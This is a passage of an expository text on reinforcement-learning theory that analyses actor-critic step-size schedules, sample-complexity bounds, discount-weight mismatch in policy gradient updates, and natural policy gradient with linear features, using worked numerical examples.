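1. Draw a state s from the discounted visitation distribution and an action a from the policy. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and draw a next action a′.
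2. Compute the advantage according to the critic, Â(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ over b of π(b|s) × Q̂(s,b).
3. Add η/(1−γ) × Â(s,a) to the logit θ(s,a).
4. Compute the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γQ̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a), and add β times this error to Q̂(s,a).

The pair (s,a) occurs with probability d(s) × π(a|s), so with a perfect critic, step 3 is on average an exact gradient step. Step 4 uses the critic's estimate at the next pair in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode.

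In the two-state example, suppose the critic is exact for the coin-flip policy, so Q̂ is 4.4875 for staying on the right and 3.2625 for leaving. If the learner stays on the right, the TD error is +0.55 when it next chooses to stay again and −0.55 when it chooses to leave. These errors average to zero, but with a constant β they would keep moving a correct entry up and down, so either β has to shrink or the algorithm has to average out the noise.

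The correct values also change as the policy improves. The value of staying on the right rises from 4.49 under the coin-flip policy to 10 under the optimal policy. The advantage of moving right from the left state turns positive once the policy stays on the right often enough, but a critic that lags behind still estimates it as negative, so the actor keeps learning the wrong action.

### Three schedules

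The simplest schedule trains the critic in an inner loop. The actor is held fixed while the critic learns from a batch of data, and then takes one step. The critic's error shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples per actor step. NPG with a constant step size needs on the order of 1/ε steps, for a total on the order of 1/ε³ samples. If the actor converges geometrically, the number of steps is only logarithmic in 1/ε and the total falls to about 1/ε², a power of ε that no algorithm can improve on.

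The theory is simplest when the critic is trained in an inner loop, but the learner must then freeze its policy during each loop. Sample counts can also understate computation. According to Kumar and colleagues, one buffer-based method has a sample complexity of ε⁻³ but processes samples about ε⁻⁵ times in total.

Two-timescale methods update both tables after every transition, but the actor's step size η shrinks faster than the critic's step size β. The ratio η/β goes to zero, so the critic eventually evaluates an almost fixed policy. The drawback is that the actor moves more and more slowly.

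With a single timescale, the step-size ratio η/β stays constant. Most practical algorithms are closer to this schedule, which is the hardest to analyse because neither table settles relative to the other.

### Two timescales on a single trajectory

*Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Time-Scale Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Doan and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner that follows a single trajectory without resets. The critic makes the TD update above. The actor then makes the NPG update in every state, with Q̂ in place of the true action-values. To keep exploring, the learner draws a uniformly random action with probability u and follows π otherwise.

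A four-state MDP shows why the random actions matter. In state 1, one action almost always keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 0.1, while the other leads towards state 4, where the agent can get a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth about 1 and leaving about 7.3. Without random actions, the critic learns the value of the small reward first, and the actor soon makes leaving so unlikely that the learner stops trying it. Almost all of the ten runs without random actions settled on staying, while the runs with random actions learned to leave.

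The theorem's rates follow from a balance of four errors. The critic corrects its rarest entries at a rate proportional to βu, while sampling noise adds β² to the squared error and the moving policy shifts the target by about η per step. Leaving out constants, the balance is:

- sampling noise in the critic, √(β/u)
- the critic's lag behind the policy, η/(βu)
- the actor's unfinished progress, 1 divided by the sum of all its step sizes
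- the loss from random actions, u

If η shrinks like t^(−5/6), β like t^(−1/2) and u like t^(−1/6), each of the four terms is of order T^(−1/6) after T transitions. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε⁻⁶ transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors. If u is held fixed during the run, the best step sizes shrink like t^(−3/4) for the actor and t^(−1/2) for the critic, and the error is of order 1/(uT^(1/4)) + u. Reaching an error of ε then takes about ε⁻⁸ transitions, with u chosen proportional to ε. Both guarantees are for a policy drawn at random from those the run produced.

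The theorem assumes that the state sequence is ergodic under every deterministic policy, meaning that it keeps returning to every state and has no fixed period. Any task with a terminal state violates this assumption, and so does the two-state example, where always playing L never reaches the right state.

*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives a guarantee for single runs instead of an average over runs. With high probability, the actor's parameters stay within a neighbourhood of their target from some time n₀ onward. The result is for average reward per step, and it assumes that the critic is linear in given features and that the objective is strongly concave. It therefore does not cover tabular softmax policies, whose value is not even concave. In the experiments, the target was the average endpoint of long runs of the same algorithm,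 so the shrinking distances show that runs agree with one another but not that they end at an optimum.

One can also reverse the two speeds, making the actor fast and the critic slow. The actor is then nearly greedy for the current value estimates, and each critic step resembles a step of value iteration instead of policy iteration. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) proves a sample complexity of about ε⁻² for this "critic-actor" schedule, again for average reward and linear features. This looks like the best possible rate, but the results it is compared with give the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient norm below ε, which measures closeness to stationarity rather than the gap in value.

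### One timescale: from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³

For softmax policies, the inequality of Mei and colleagues bounds the gap by √|S| × C/c times the gradient's length, where c is the optimal-action probability and C is the largest ratio d\*(s)/d(s) during training. Several analyses of single-timescale methods prove that the average squared gradient falls like k^(−1/2) after k updates. The gradient's length, and therefore the gap, then falls like k^(−1/4), so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ updates.

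This route treats the objective as an arbitrary smooth function and brings in the inequality only at the end. Kumar and colleagues improve the rate in their 2025 paper by using it at every update. Let a be the expected gap, y² the expected squared gradient and z² the expected squared error of the critic. Leaving out constant factors, they prove

new a ≤ a − ηy² + ηyz + η²,

new z² ≤ z² − βz² + β² + η² + ηyz,

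a ≤ y.

In the first line, the gradient step reduces the gap by ηy², the critic's error offsets part of this reduction, and sampling noise adds η². In the second, the critic contracts towards the current values, while noise and changes in the policy move it away from them. Neither a nor z² has to fall at every update, because a large gradient helps the actor but also moves the critic's target.

Their sum x = a + z² behaves better. If β is a sufficiently large multiple of η, the two negative terms outweigh both copies of ηyz, and

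new x ≤ x − ηx² + η².

Progress stalls when the last two terms are equal, at x = √η. If η shrinks like k^(−1/2), x shrinks like k^(−1/4), which is the old rate. Shrinking η faster lowers the noise but also slows learning, because x cannot fall faster than 1 divided by the sum of the step sizes. The two limits on x match when η and β shrink like k^(−2/3), and x then shrinks like k^(−1/3). This gives a sample complexity of ε⁻³. The guarantee covers the latest policy, averaged over runs.

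In simulations on random MDPs with 5 to 50 states, the k^(−2/3) schedule produced the best final policies, although schedules that decayed more slowly did better at first. The simulations drew states uniformly instead of from the visitation distribution.

### Momentum and a replay buffer

The remaining obstacle is the noise term η². In 2026, Kumar and colleagues reduced it by making two changes to the critic. They left the actor unchanged because a finer analysis shows that its noise shrinks on its own. The average squared advantage shrinks along with the gradient and the critic's error, much as the gradient noise does in softmax bandits.

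The first change is a form of momentum called STORM. Instead of the latest TD error, the critic follows a running estimate h of the average correction:

new h = (TD error of a sampled transition under the current tables) + (1−ν) × (old h − TD error of the same transition under the previous tables).

Ordinary momentum averages over outdated corrections. This method evaluates the same transition under the current and previous pairs of tables, which measures how much the correction has changed and cancels most of the sampling noise. It therefore has to store the previous tables too.

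The second change is that the critic draws its transition from a buffer of the most recent samples, which holds a fixed fraction of all samples so far. A changing policy also changes the visitation distribution, which would otherwise add an error at every update. One new sample changes the mixture in the buffer by only about 1/k.

Let w² be the expected squared error of h. With β proportional to η and ν proportional to η², the system becomes, up to constants,

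new a ≤ a − ηy² + ηz² + η³,

new z² ≤ z² − ηz² + ηw² + ηy² + η²y + η³,

new w² ≤ w² − η²w² + η²z² + η⁴.

The noise in the first two lines is now η³ instead of η². The momentum error changes more slowly than the other two, so a plain sum no longer works, but the weighted sum x = ηa + ηz² + w² satisfies new x ≤ x − x² + η⁴. With η of order k^(−1/2), x falls like 1/k, and a, which is at most x/η, falls like k^(−1/2). Getting a below ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻² steps.

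| Analysis | Actor's steps | Critic's steps | Samples for a gap of ε | Factor when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodadadian and colleagues, fixed exploration | t^(−3/4) | t^(−1/2) | ε⁻⁸ | 256 |
| Khodadadian and colleagues, decaying exploration | t^(−5/6) | t^(−1/2) | ε⁻⁶ | 64 |
| One timescale, through stationarity | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) | ε⁻⁴ | 16 |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | t^(−2/3) | t^(−2/3) | ε⁻³ | 8 |
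| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2), momentum t^(−1) | ε⁻² | 4 |

The buffer grows without limit. With a fraction of one tenth, it holds 100,000 transitions after a million updates. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a worst-case requirement and expect a moderate fixed size to work in practice. In a finite MDP, a buffer that keeps everything can be stored as a count for each combination of state, action and next state. But those counts can also be used to estimate the transition probabilities, so a learner could plan with the estimated model and do without an actor.

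### An exploration condition that excludes the optimum

Both single-timescale proofs assume that the critic contracts at a uniform rate. In the 2025 version, there must be a λ > 0 such that, for every policy and every error vector v = Q − Q̂,

⟨v, D(I − γP)v⟩ ≥ λ‖v‖²,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the frequencies d(s) × π(a|s) and P holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs. If v is 1 for one pair and 0 elsewhere, the left side is at most that pair's frequency. So every action in every state must keep a frequency of at least λ, however bad the action is.

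An optimal policy normally gives inferior actions a probability of zero. In the two-state example, taking the wrong action once and acting optimally afterward lowers the return by 0.4 in the left state and 1.9 in the right state. By the performance difference lemma, a policy that takes each wrong action with frequency at least λ falls short of the optimal return by at least 10 × (0.4 + 1.9) × λ = 23λ. The theorem's assumption therefore keeps the gap at or above 23λ, which contradicts its conclusion that the gap goes to zero. The same contradiction arises in every MDP with an inferior action.

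The 2026 version replaces D with the mixture in the buffer, whose entries must also stay above a positive constant. Averaging over past policies only delays the problem, because old samples leave the buffer or make up a shrinking share of it. Khodadadian and colleagues had already objected to such conditions and used random actions to avoid them.

The constant λ also shows how little "single timescale" says about actual step sizes. The 2025 proof sets β/η to

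(1−γ)/(2λ) × (2γ√|S| × |A|/(1−γ)³ + 2/(1−γ))².

In the two-state example, λ is at most ¼ because the four frequencies add up to 1. So β is at least five million times η, even though the two step sizes shrink at the same rate.

### Whether c stays above zero

The inequality a ≤ y omits the factor √|S| × C/c. When this factor is carried through the 2025 proof, the bound on the number of samples grows as its fourth power. For the bandit with the long plateau, where c was 0.0038, 1/c⁴ is about 5 × 10⁹. In MDPs, c can be doubly exponentially small even with exact gradients.

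Full support of μ keeps C finite. Both papers give three reasons why c stays positive: the logits start at zero, the logits stay bounded, and the policy approaches an optimal one. Starting at zero fixes only the initial probabilities. Nothing in the algorithms bounds the logits, and an optimal softmax policy normally needs unbounded ones. The last reason assumes the convergence that the theorem is meant to prove. With exact gradients, Mei and colleagues could rely on an earlier proof that gradient ascent converges, but neither paper proves this for random updates. The recursions also need a single positive lower bound on c that holds across all runs, which sampled updates do not provide.

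This gap in the argument could affect the rate. Suppose an optimal action looks worse than the alternative for the first k updates, as moving right does at first in the two-state example. By the earlier plateau calculation, its probability falls roughly like 1 divided by the sum of the step sizes, which is k^(−1/3) for the 2025 schedule. The guaranteed progress per update contains the factor ηc², which is then of order k^(−4/3), and the sum of these factors over all k is finite. So as long as the action looks worse, the recursion does not guarantee that the optimality gap closes. A complete proof would have to show that this phase ends and bound its length.

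### Drawing the states

Both papers count one sample per update, but that sample must come from the discounted visitation distribution of the current policy. Drawing such a state by random stopping, as in the last section, takes about 1/(1−γ) transitions, so at γ = 0.99 the number of transitions needed is about 100 times the stated number of samples.

The papers also misdescribe this procedure by choosing a state uniformly at random from the whole trajectory instead of the state where the trajectory stops. At γ = 0.9, this selects the first state with probability 0.26 instead of 0.1.

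### Separating exploration from the actor

Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, avoid most of these difficulties by collecting all the data along a single trajectory with a fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability. At each step, the actor moves part of the way towards an NPG or softened policy-iteration update, with a step size that stays a constant fraction of the critic's. Since the actor doesn't collect the data, it can become deterministic while the critic still gets data on the other actions.

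The critic must then evaluate a policy that did not generate its data. One version averages Q̂ over the actor's probabilities at the next state. In the two-state example, this removes the ±0.55 noise because the transitions are deterministic. The other version uses the action the behaviour policy took, weighted by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This takes less computation when there are many actions, but the critic's values may become unbounded, which makes the proof harder.

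The latest policy reaches accuracy ε after about ε⁻² transitions, up to logarithmic factors. The only condition on the MDP is that some policy, which the learner need not know, can get from every state to every other. The two-state example satisfies this condition, but the corridor does not because its goal is absorbing. The corridor would satisfy it if the goal sent the agent back to the start.

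The theorem still depends on exploration, because its constants depend on how often the behaviour policy visits the rarest state. If the last state of the 600-state chain returned the agent to state 0, the theorem would apply, but a uniformly random behaviour policy would still almost never reach the reward.

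## Sampling states without the discount weights

The single-timescale proofs draw each state from the discounted visitation distribution d(s), which takes about 1/(1−γ) transitions per state. Most implementations avoid this by running the current policy, storing every transition in a buffer and averaging over the buffer with equal weights, although the policy gradient theorem weights a state reached at step t by γ^t. They still discount inside the value estimate, where Q weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

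Omitting the discount weights matters most in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode should carry 63% of the total weight, but they carry 10% when all steps are weighted equally.

### What the unweighted update follows

Let f(s) be the share of all collected steps that the policy spends in state s. If the task never ends, f is the stationary distribution, which one more step of the policy leaves unchanged. Averaging the equation V(s) = expected reward + γ × expected V(next state) over f therefore gives

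(1−γ) × Σ over s of f(s) × V(s) = average reward per step.

Differentiating both sides gives

gradient of the average reward = Σ over s of f(s) × Σ over a of Q(s,a) × ∇π(a|s) + (1−γ) × Σ over s of V(s) × ∇f(s).

The first term is the unweighted update. The second term, which the update omits, is the policy's effect on how often each state is visited. If the policy does not affect the state frequencies, the second term is zero and the update is the gradient of the average reward.

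Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, established this kind of link for natural-gradient methods. He found that several popular algorithms omitted the factor γ^t and so did not follow the natural gradient of the discounted return, although some of their authors had claimed they did. He also derived versions with the factor, but called them impractical and recommended them only where the discounted return has to be maximised. With exact advantages and a tabular softmax policy, the factor makes no difference because the natural-gradient step contains no state weights.

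A policy usually does influence which states come up. For episodic tasks, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the unweighted update need not be the gradient of any function. Their proof uses two states. In state 1, action a₁ leads to state 2 without a reward and a₂ ends the episode. In state 2, a₁ pays 1 and a₂ pays nothing, and both end the episode. If p and q are the probabilities of a₁ in the two states, each with its own logit, the discounted return is γpq and the updates are:

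| | Logit in state 1 | Logit in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | γ × q × p(1−p) | γ × p × q(1−q) |
| Unweighted update | γ × q × p(1−p) | p × q(1−q) |

Suppose the unweighted update were the gradient of some function J, and start with p and q both close to 0. Raising p to 1 first hardly changes J, and raising q to 1 afterwards adds 1. In the opposite order, raising q hardly changes J and raising p afterwards adds γ. Both routes end at the same policy, so J would need two different values there. (Nota and Thomas argue from the mixed second derivatives, which would have to be equal but differ by (1−γ) × p(1−p) × q(1−q).)

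Omitting the discount weights does no harm in this MDP, because both components still have the right sign, though the second is too large by a factor of 1/γ.

### Shared parameters and the worst possible policy

When one parameter controls several states, the weights decide which state wins a conflict. Nota and Thomas show this with γ = 0 and a single parameter that sets the probability p of action a₁ in every state. Two choices affect the rewards:

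- In the first state, a₁ pays +1 and a₂ pays −1. Both lead to the second state.
- In the second state, a₁ pays −2 and leads to a later reward of +100, while a₂ pays +2 and leads to a later reward of −100.

Always playing a₁ is best by either measure. The discounted return is then +1, the first reward alone, and the total return is +99.

With γ = 0, Q contains only the immediate reward, so the first state contributes 2p(1−p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1−p). The true gradient of the discounted return gives the second state zero weight, so following it increases p. The unweighted update is the sum of the two contributions, −2p(1−p), so p falls towards 0. In the limit, the discounted return is −1 and the total return is −99, both the lowest of any policy.

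The same thing can happen at an ordinary discount factor if the delays are longer. Suppose γ = 0.99, with 100 steps between the two choices and 600 steps between the second choice and the reward of ±100. Without the common factor p(1−p), the second state now contributes −4 + 200 × 0.99^600, or about −3.5. The unweighted update is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. With the discount weights it is 2 − 0.99^100 × 3.5, or about +0.7.

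Parameter sharing is normal in a neural network, and it also occurs when the agent cannot tell two states apart. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted explicit discount weights from the actor's update, and only one of the original papers pointed this out. The counterexample does not automatically apply to all of them, since some also use old data, entropy bonuses or rescaled gradients.

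### Why a table tolerates the missing weights

With separate parameters for each state, the weight of a state only scales the step taken there. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, use this to analyse updates in which arbitrary nonnegative weights replace d(s). With exact action-values, no such update lowers the value of any state, under either the direct or the softmax parameterisation, so the values converge. The limit is optimal if, in every state, the step size times the weight sums to infinity over the updates.

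The proof is by contradiction. If some action still had a positive advantage in the limit, each update would improve the policy in that state by at least an amount proportional to the weight. Because the weights sum to infinity, the value would eventually exceed its upper bound. The condition is also necessary, because if the sum is finite in some state, some choice of rewards keeps the updates from converging to the optimum.

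An infinite sum can still grow very slowly. In the two-state example with every episode starting on the left, softmax gradient ascent satisfies the condition but recovers too slowly to be practical. Laroche and Tachet des Combes saw similar delays on hard planning problems and recommend a sum that grows in proportion to the number of updates.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show that the unweighted update meets that stronger standard. They assume exact expected updates and a start distribution that covers every state. They also assume that every policy eventually ends the episode or, in tasks that never end, that the state sequence is ergodic under every policy. Under these assumptions, f(s) has a positive lower bound shared by all policies, and the value converges to the optimum at any constant step size.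 The theorem does not cover the left-right example because that example is not ergodic under every policy.

In tasks that never end, this lower bound comes from ergodicity, and the choice of start distribution no longer helps. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that discounting guarantees every state a weight of at least (1−γ)μ(s), whereas the stationary distribution does not depend on μ. Episodic tasks keep a lower bound of roughly μ(s) divided by the longest expected episode length. So when episodes are much longer than the effective horizon, adding varied starting states improves coverage less without the discount weights than with them.

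### Which update is faster near the optimum

Late in training, a softmax policy with K actions behaves in each state like the bandit whose error was (K−1)/(ηKt). If the update gives state s the weight w(s), the step size there is in effect η × w(s), and the average loss per visit to s is about (K−1)/(η × w(s) × K × t). The performance difference lemma adds up these losses over the states that the optimal policy visits:

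error ≈ 1/(1−γ) × (K−1)/(ηKt) × Σ over s of d\*(s)/w(s).

With the discount weights, w(s) tends to d\*(s) and the sum is the number of states. Without them, w(s) tends to f\*(s), the undiscounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in s. Wang and colleagues prove that these coefficients are exact in the limit if each state has a single optimal action. (Their weights add up to 1 in both updates, so neither update contains the factor 1/(1−γ), and they train and evaluate from the same start distribution.) The error without the weights, divided by the error with them, therefore tends to

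the average over all states of d\*(s)/f\*(s).

The unweighted update is faster when this ratio is below 1.

If the next state in an MDP with two states and two actions is drawn from (0.8, 0.2) whatever the current state and action, the undiscounted state distribution is (0.8, 0.2) for every policy. With γ = 0.5, the discounted distribution is halfway between the start distribution and (0.8, 0.2).

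| Start distribution | Discounted distribution | Ratio | Late error with weights | Late error without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.65/0.8 + 0.35/0.2)/2 = 1.28 | 2/(ηt) | 2.56/(ηt) |
| (0.98, 0.02) | (0.89, 0.11) | (0.89/0.8 + 0.11/0.2)/2 = 0.83 | 2/(ηt) | 1.66/(ηt) |

From the uniform start, the second state's discounted weight is 0.35, but undiscounted sampling gives it only 0.2, so learning there is slower and most of the remaining error is in that state. From the start (0.98, 0.02), the second state gets more than its discounted weight, and the faster learning there outweighs the slower learning in the first state. At γ = 0.99 the choice of weights makes little difference, since the ratio from the uniform start is only 1.006.

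Wang and colleagues confirmed the coefficients on a similar two-state MDP and on a 4 × 4 grid. But these limits do not describe plateaus. In the example, actions do not affect transitions, so each state is a separate bandit and its weight only changes how fast the policy learns there. From the uniform start, dropping the weights makes a plateau last 1.75 times as long in the second state and 0.81 times as long in the first.

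### The size of the error for other policies

For policies that are not tables, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two update directions, again with weights that add up to 1. Suppose every policy ends the episode within m steps with probability at least 1−α, rewards are at most R in absolute value, and the gradient of each action probability has length at most G. The directions then differ by at most

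2G × |A| × m² × R/(1−α)² × (1−γ).

A similar bound holds for tasks that never end, with constants that depend on how quickly the state distribution becomes independent of the initial state. In both cases the error is of order 1−γ. If the objective is also smooth and the steps are small enough, the norm of the exact gradient repeatedly returns to roughly this level or below.

The worst-policy example satisfies this guarantee, which concerns stationarity. In that example, the exact gradient contains the factor p(1−p), which goes to 0 as p does, so the policy becomes nearly stationary while its value approaches the minimum.

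The constants can also be large. The proof first shows that the discounted and undiscounted distributions differ by at most 2m(1−γ)/(1−α), measured as the sum of absolute differences over states. For episodes of exactly 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, although the difference can never exceed 2. If the state includes the time step, the actual difference is about 1.34 at γ = 0.99 and 0.25 at γ = 0.999. The approximation is therefore good when the effective horizon is long compared with the episode, or with the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the state distribution.

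Wang and colleagues also trained small actor-critic networks on a cliff-grid task that never ends, a slippery grid called FrozenLake, and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing up to a target height. They compared uniform weights with γ^t weights over ten random seeds. As γ approached 1, the learning curves became more alike and the difference between the two gradient estimates generally shrank. At smaller discount factors, the networks often learned faster with uniform weights, although on the cliff grid they sometimes improved faster at first with γ^t weights.

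### Putting the weights back

The right correction depends on the objective. Many practitioners judge a policy by its undiscounted total reward. For that objective, weighting the sampled states equally is correct, and the approximation comes from the discount inside Q. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that slowly raising γ towards 1 as the learning rate falls recovers the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted objective.

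For the discounted objective, the direct remedy is to multiply each transition's update by γ^t. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested this correction in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They used 12 tasks, each combining a simulated robot (Ant or HalfCheetah) with a discount factor. Uncorrected PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even when scored by discounted return.

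The correction probably adds noise. If the noise is independent across steps, weighting a long trajectory by γ^t reduces its effective sample size to about (1+γ)/(1−γ) steps, which is 199 at γ = 0.99 and 19 at γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues propose another explanation for the correction's weaker results, that late transitions help the network learn useful features. To test this, they gave the policy network two outputs on top of shared layers. The first chooses the actions and learns with weights γ^t, while the second learns with weights 1−γ^t and affects behaviour only through the shared layers. By the end of training, this version roughly matched uncorrected PPO in five of the eight tasks where PPO had won. For Ant with discount factors of 0.95 and below, its advantage over the plain correction was unclear.

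They then reversed the sign of every reward after the first step at which γ^t is below 0.05, which is step 29 at γ = 0.9. Later rewards therefore favour the opposite behaviour but contribute almost nothing to the discounted return. Uncorrected PPO performed much worse than both the plain correction and the two-output version in 10 of the 12 tasks.

Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, reduce the noise by averaging γ^t over all visits to a state. If a trajectory visits a state at steps 3 and 103 with γ = 0.99, the plain correction uses weights of 0.97 and 0.36, and the averaged correction uses 0.66 for both. Multiplied by (1−γ) times the trajectory length, the average converges to d(s)/f(s), the weight that makes undiscounted samples give the true gradient. The late-stage speed ratio of Wang and colleagues is the unweighted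 average of d(s)/f(s) over all states under the optimal policy.

In a large problem, a second network learns the factor by regression, predicting γ^t from the state. Che and colleagues report that the corrected algorithms matched or beat the originals on several standard control benchmarks, with gains where the missing weights caused substantial bias. The method depends on states recurring at different times. If the state includes the time step, as it does in the robot tasks of Zhang and colleagues, no state recurs within an episode and the exact average is γ^t itself. Any noise reduction then comes from the regression network giving similar outputs for similar states.

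## Replacing the table with features or a neural network

No table can hold an entry for every camera image or every position in Go, so large problems need a policy that shares parameters across states. The simplest is the log-linear policy. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s,a) with d entries, and π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(s,a)), where θ is a vector of d parameters. A table is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

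### Two states that share a parameter

Suppose each episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability and ends after one action. Betting gives a reward of 1 in A and −½ in B, and passing gives 0 in both. The policy has a single parameter θ. The logit for betting is θ in A and 4θ in B, and the logit for passing is always 0.

The best policy overall bets in A, passes in B and earns 0.5 per episode. No value of θ produces it, because betting in A requires a large positive θ and passing in B requires a large negative one. The best policy in this class bets in both states and earns 0.25 per episode, and the policy's expected earnings approach that figure as θ grows.

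Gradient ascent from θ = 0 doesn't even get that far. State A contributes 0.125 to the gradient and state B contributes −0.25, because the same change in θ moves the logit in B four times as far. So θ falls and settles at about −0.46. There the policy bets with probability 0.14 in B but only 0.39 in A, and earns 0.16.

Training covers both states and the gradient is exact, so missing coverage and sampling noise do not cause the failure. NPG with small steps stops at the same point, because with one parameter it only rescales the gradient step. Gradient domination fails here because the class is not closed under policy improvement. From every θ, policy iteration would bet in A and pass in B, which no policy in the class does.

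### What natural policy gradient can still guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues allow for a class that contains no optimal policy. They bound the gap between the learned policy and any comparator policy one cares to name, which may lie outside the class. One of their algorithms, Q-NPG, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate Q for the state-action pairs it meets.
2. Fit these estimates by regression. Find the weights w, of length at most W, that minimise the average of (Q(s,a) − w · φ(s,a))².
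3. Add ηw to θ.

The third step multiplies π(a|s) by exp(ηw · φ(s,a)) and renormalises, so it is the tabular NPG update with fitted values in place of exact ones.

Episodes start from a distribution ν over state-action pairs, which means that ν also dictates the first action. If no feature vector is longer than B, the best of the first T policies falls short of the comparator, on average over runs, by at most

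BW/(1−γ) × √(2 log |A|/T) + √(4|A| × κ × ε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √(4|A| × D × ε_approx/(1−γ)³).

The first term is optimisation error, which shrinks with more updates. The second is estimation error, where ε_stat is the extra squared error from fitting the regression to limited data. The third is approximation error, where ε_approx is the squared error that would remain in the best linear fit even with unlimited data.

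Consider the distribution over state-action pairs that picks a state as often as the comparator visits it and an action uniformly at random. The mismatch coefficient D is now the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the probability under this distribution to the probability under ν. The feature condition number κ compares the same two distributions only through the features. It is the largest ratio, over weight vectors w, of the average of (w · φ(s,a))² under the first distribution to its average under ν.

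Estimation error gets the milder factor because it is the difference between two linear functions of the same features, and is therefore linear in those features too. It can be large in the comparator's states and small under ν only if some linear function of the features is. Approximation error, which remains even with the best linear fit, can have any shape, so it can be large in exactly the states that the comparator visits and to which ν gives little weight.

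κ can be far smaller than D. Agarwal and colleagues show that a suitable ν always makes κ at most d, and that this ν can be constructed from the features alone, using at most d² state-action pairs. With ten features and a million states, κ can be 10, while D under a uniform ν can reach a million. However, the learner must be able to start episodes from those pairs or build up coverage as the policy-cover method does.

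Even when both coefficients are small, the bound requires many updates and a very accurate fit. With γ = 0.9, four actions, B = 1, W = 10 and κ = D = 10, bringing each term down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, takes about 28,000 updates. It also requires ε_stat and ε_approx to be at most 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the best linear fit can differ from Q by only about 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 10. If stochastic gradient descent does the regression, the guarantee requires on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to reach a gap of ε above the approximation term. Least squares would reduce this to ε⁻⁴ under further conditions.

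Training longer does not remove the approximation term. Agarwal and colleagues give a sharper bound, in which that term depends on the best fit's squared error on the states the comparator visits. This "transfer error" can be small even when D is infinite, but measuring it requires data from the comparator.

A problem is realizable if the Q-values of every policy are exactly linear in the features. Then ε_approx is zero, and the whole bound goes to zero with enough updates and data. Tabular problems are realizable, and so are linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The betting example is not realizable, because no single weight turns the features 1 and 4 into the rewards 1 and −½.

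For NPG proper, which fits advantages instead of Q-values, a similar theorem covers every policy class whose log-probabilities are smooth in θ, without the factor |A| in the last two terms. But the regression features are the gradients of log π, which change as θ does, so κ has to stay bounded throughout training.

### Plain gradient ascent can fail when the features fit perfectly

The quality of the linear fit does not decide whether plain softmax gradient ascent succeeds, even in bandits, although these bounds might suggest that it does for policy gradient methods. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* shows this with four small examples, in which each arm has two features and the gradients are exact. The approximation error is the length of the vector of residuals from the best linear fit to the rewards.

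| Rewards | Features of the arms, best arm first | Approximation error | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.2 | finds the best arm from every start |
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.3 | can get stuck at 8 |
| 12, 8, 3 | (8, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) | 0 | finds the best arm from every start |
| 12, 8, 4 | (8, 0), (2, 5), (2, 1) | 0 | can get stuck at 8 |

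The nearly equal errors in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Adding a constant to every reward changes the error but not the gradient, and if the fit is allowed to include a constant, the two errors become 0.32 and 1.58. The last two rows don't have this problem.

In the last row, the weights (3/2, 1) reproduce the rewards exactly. Suppose training starts at θ = (−3, −1.2), where the worst arm has 99% of the probability, the middle arm 0.8% and the best arm 5 × 10⁻⁸. Because the policy almost never plays the best arm, the gradient mainly shifts probability from the worst arm to the middle arm. Their features differ by (0, 4), so the second entry of θ rises. Each unit of that rise lowers the best arm's logit by 1 relative to the worst arm's and by 5 relative to the middle arm's.

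With a step size of 0.2, the middle arm's probability passes ½ after 12 updates, and two updates later the best arm's probability is about 10⁻¹⁰. After that, the worst arm's probability falls like 1/t, the second entry of θ grows like ¼ log t, and the best arm's probability falls like t^(−5/4). In the tabular case, a neglected action's probability shrank slowly enough that its updates summed to infinity, so its probability eventually rose again. Here the sum of t^(−5/4) is finite, so the reward stays near 8 forever.

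NPG succeeds on this example. Its regression recovers the weights (3/2, 1), so each update adds 0.2 times an arm's reward to that arm's logit. The best arm's logit equals the middle arm's after 15 updates.

What matters for plain gradient ascent is how the features order the arms. With three arms, the paper proves convergence from every start, for small enough steps, under two conditions:

- Some weight vector ranks the arms in the order of their rewards, though it need not reproduce the rewards.
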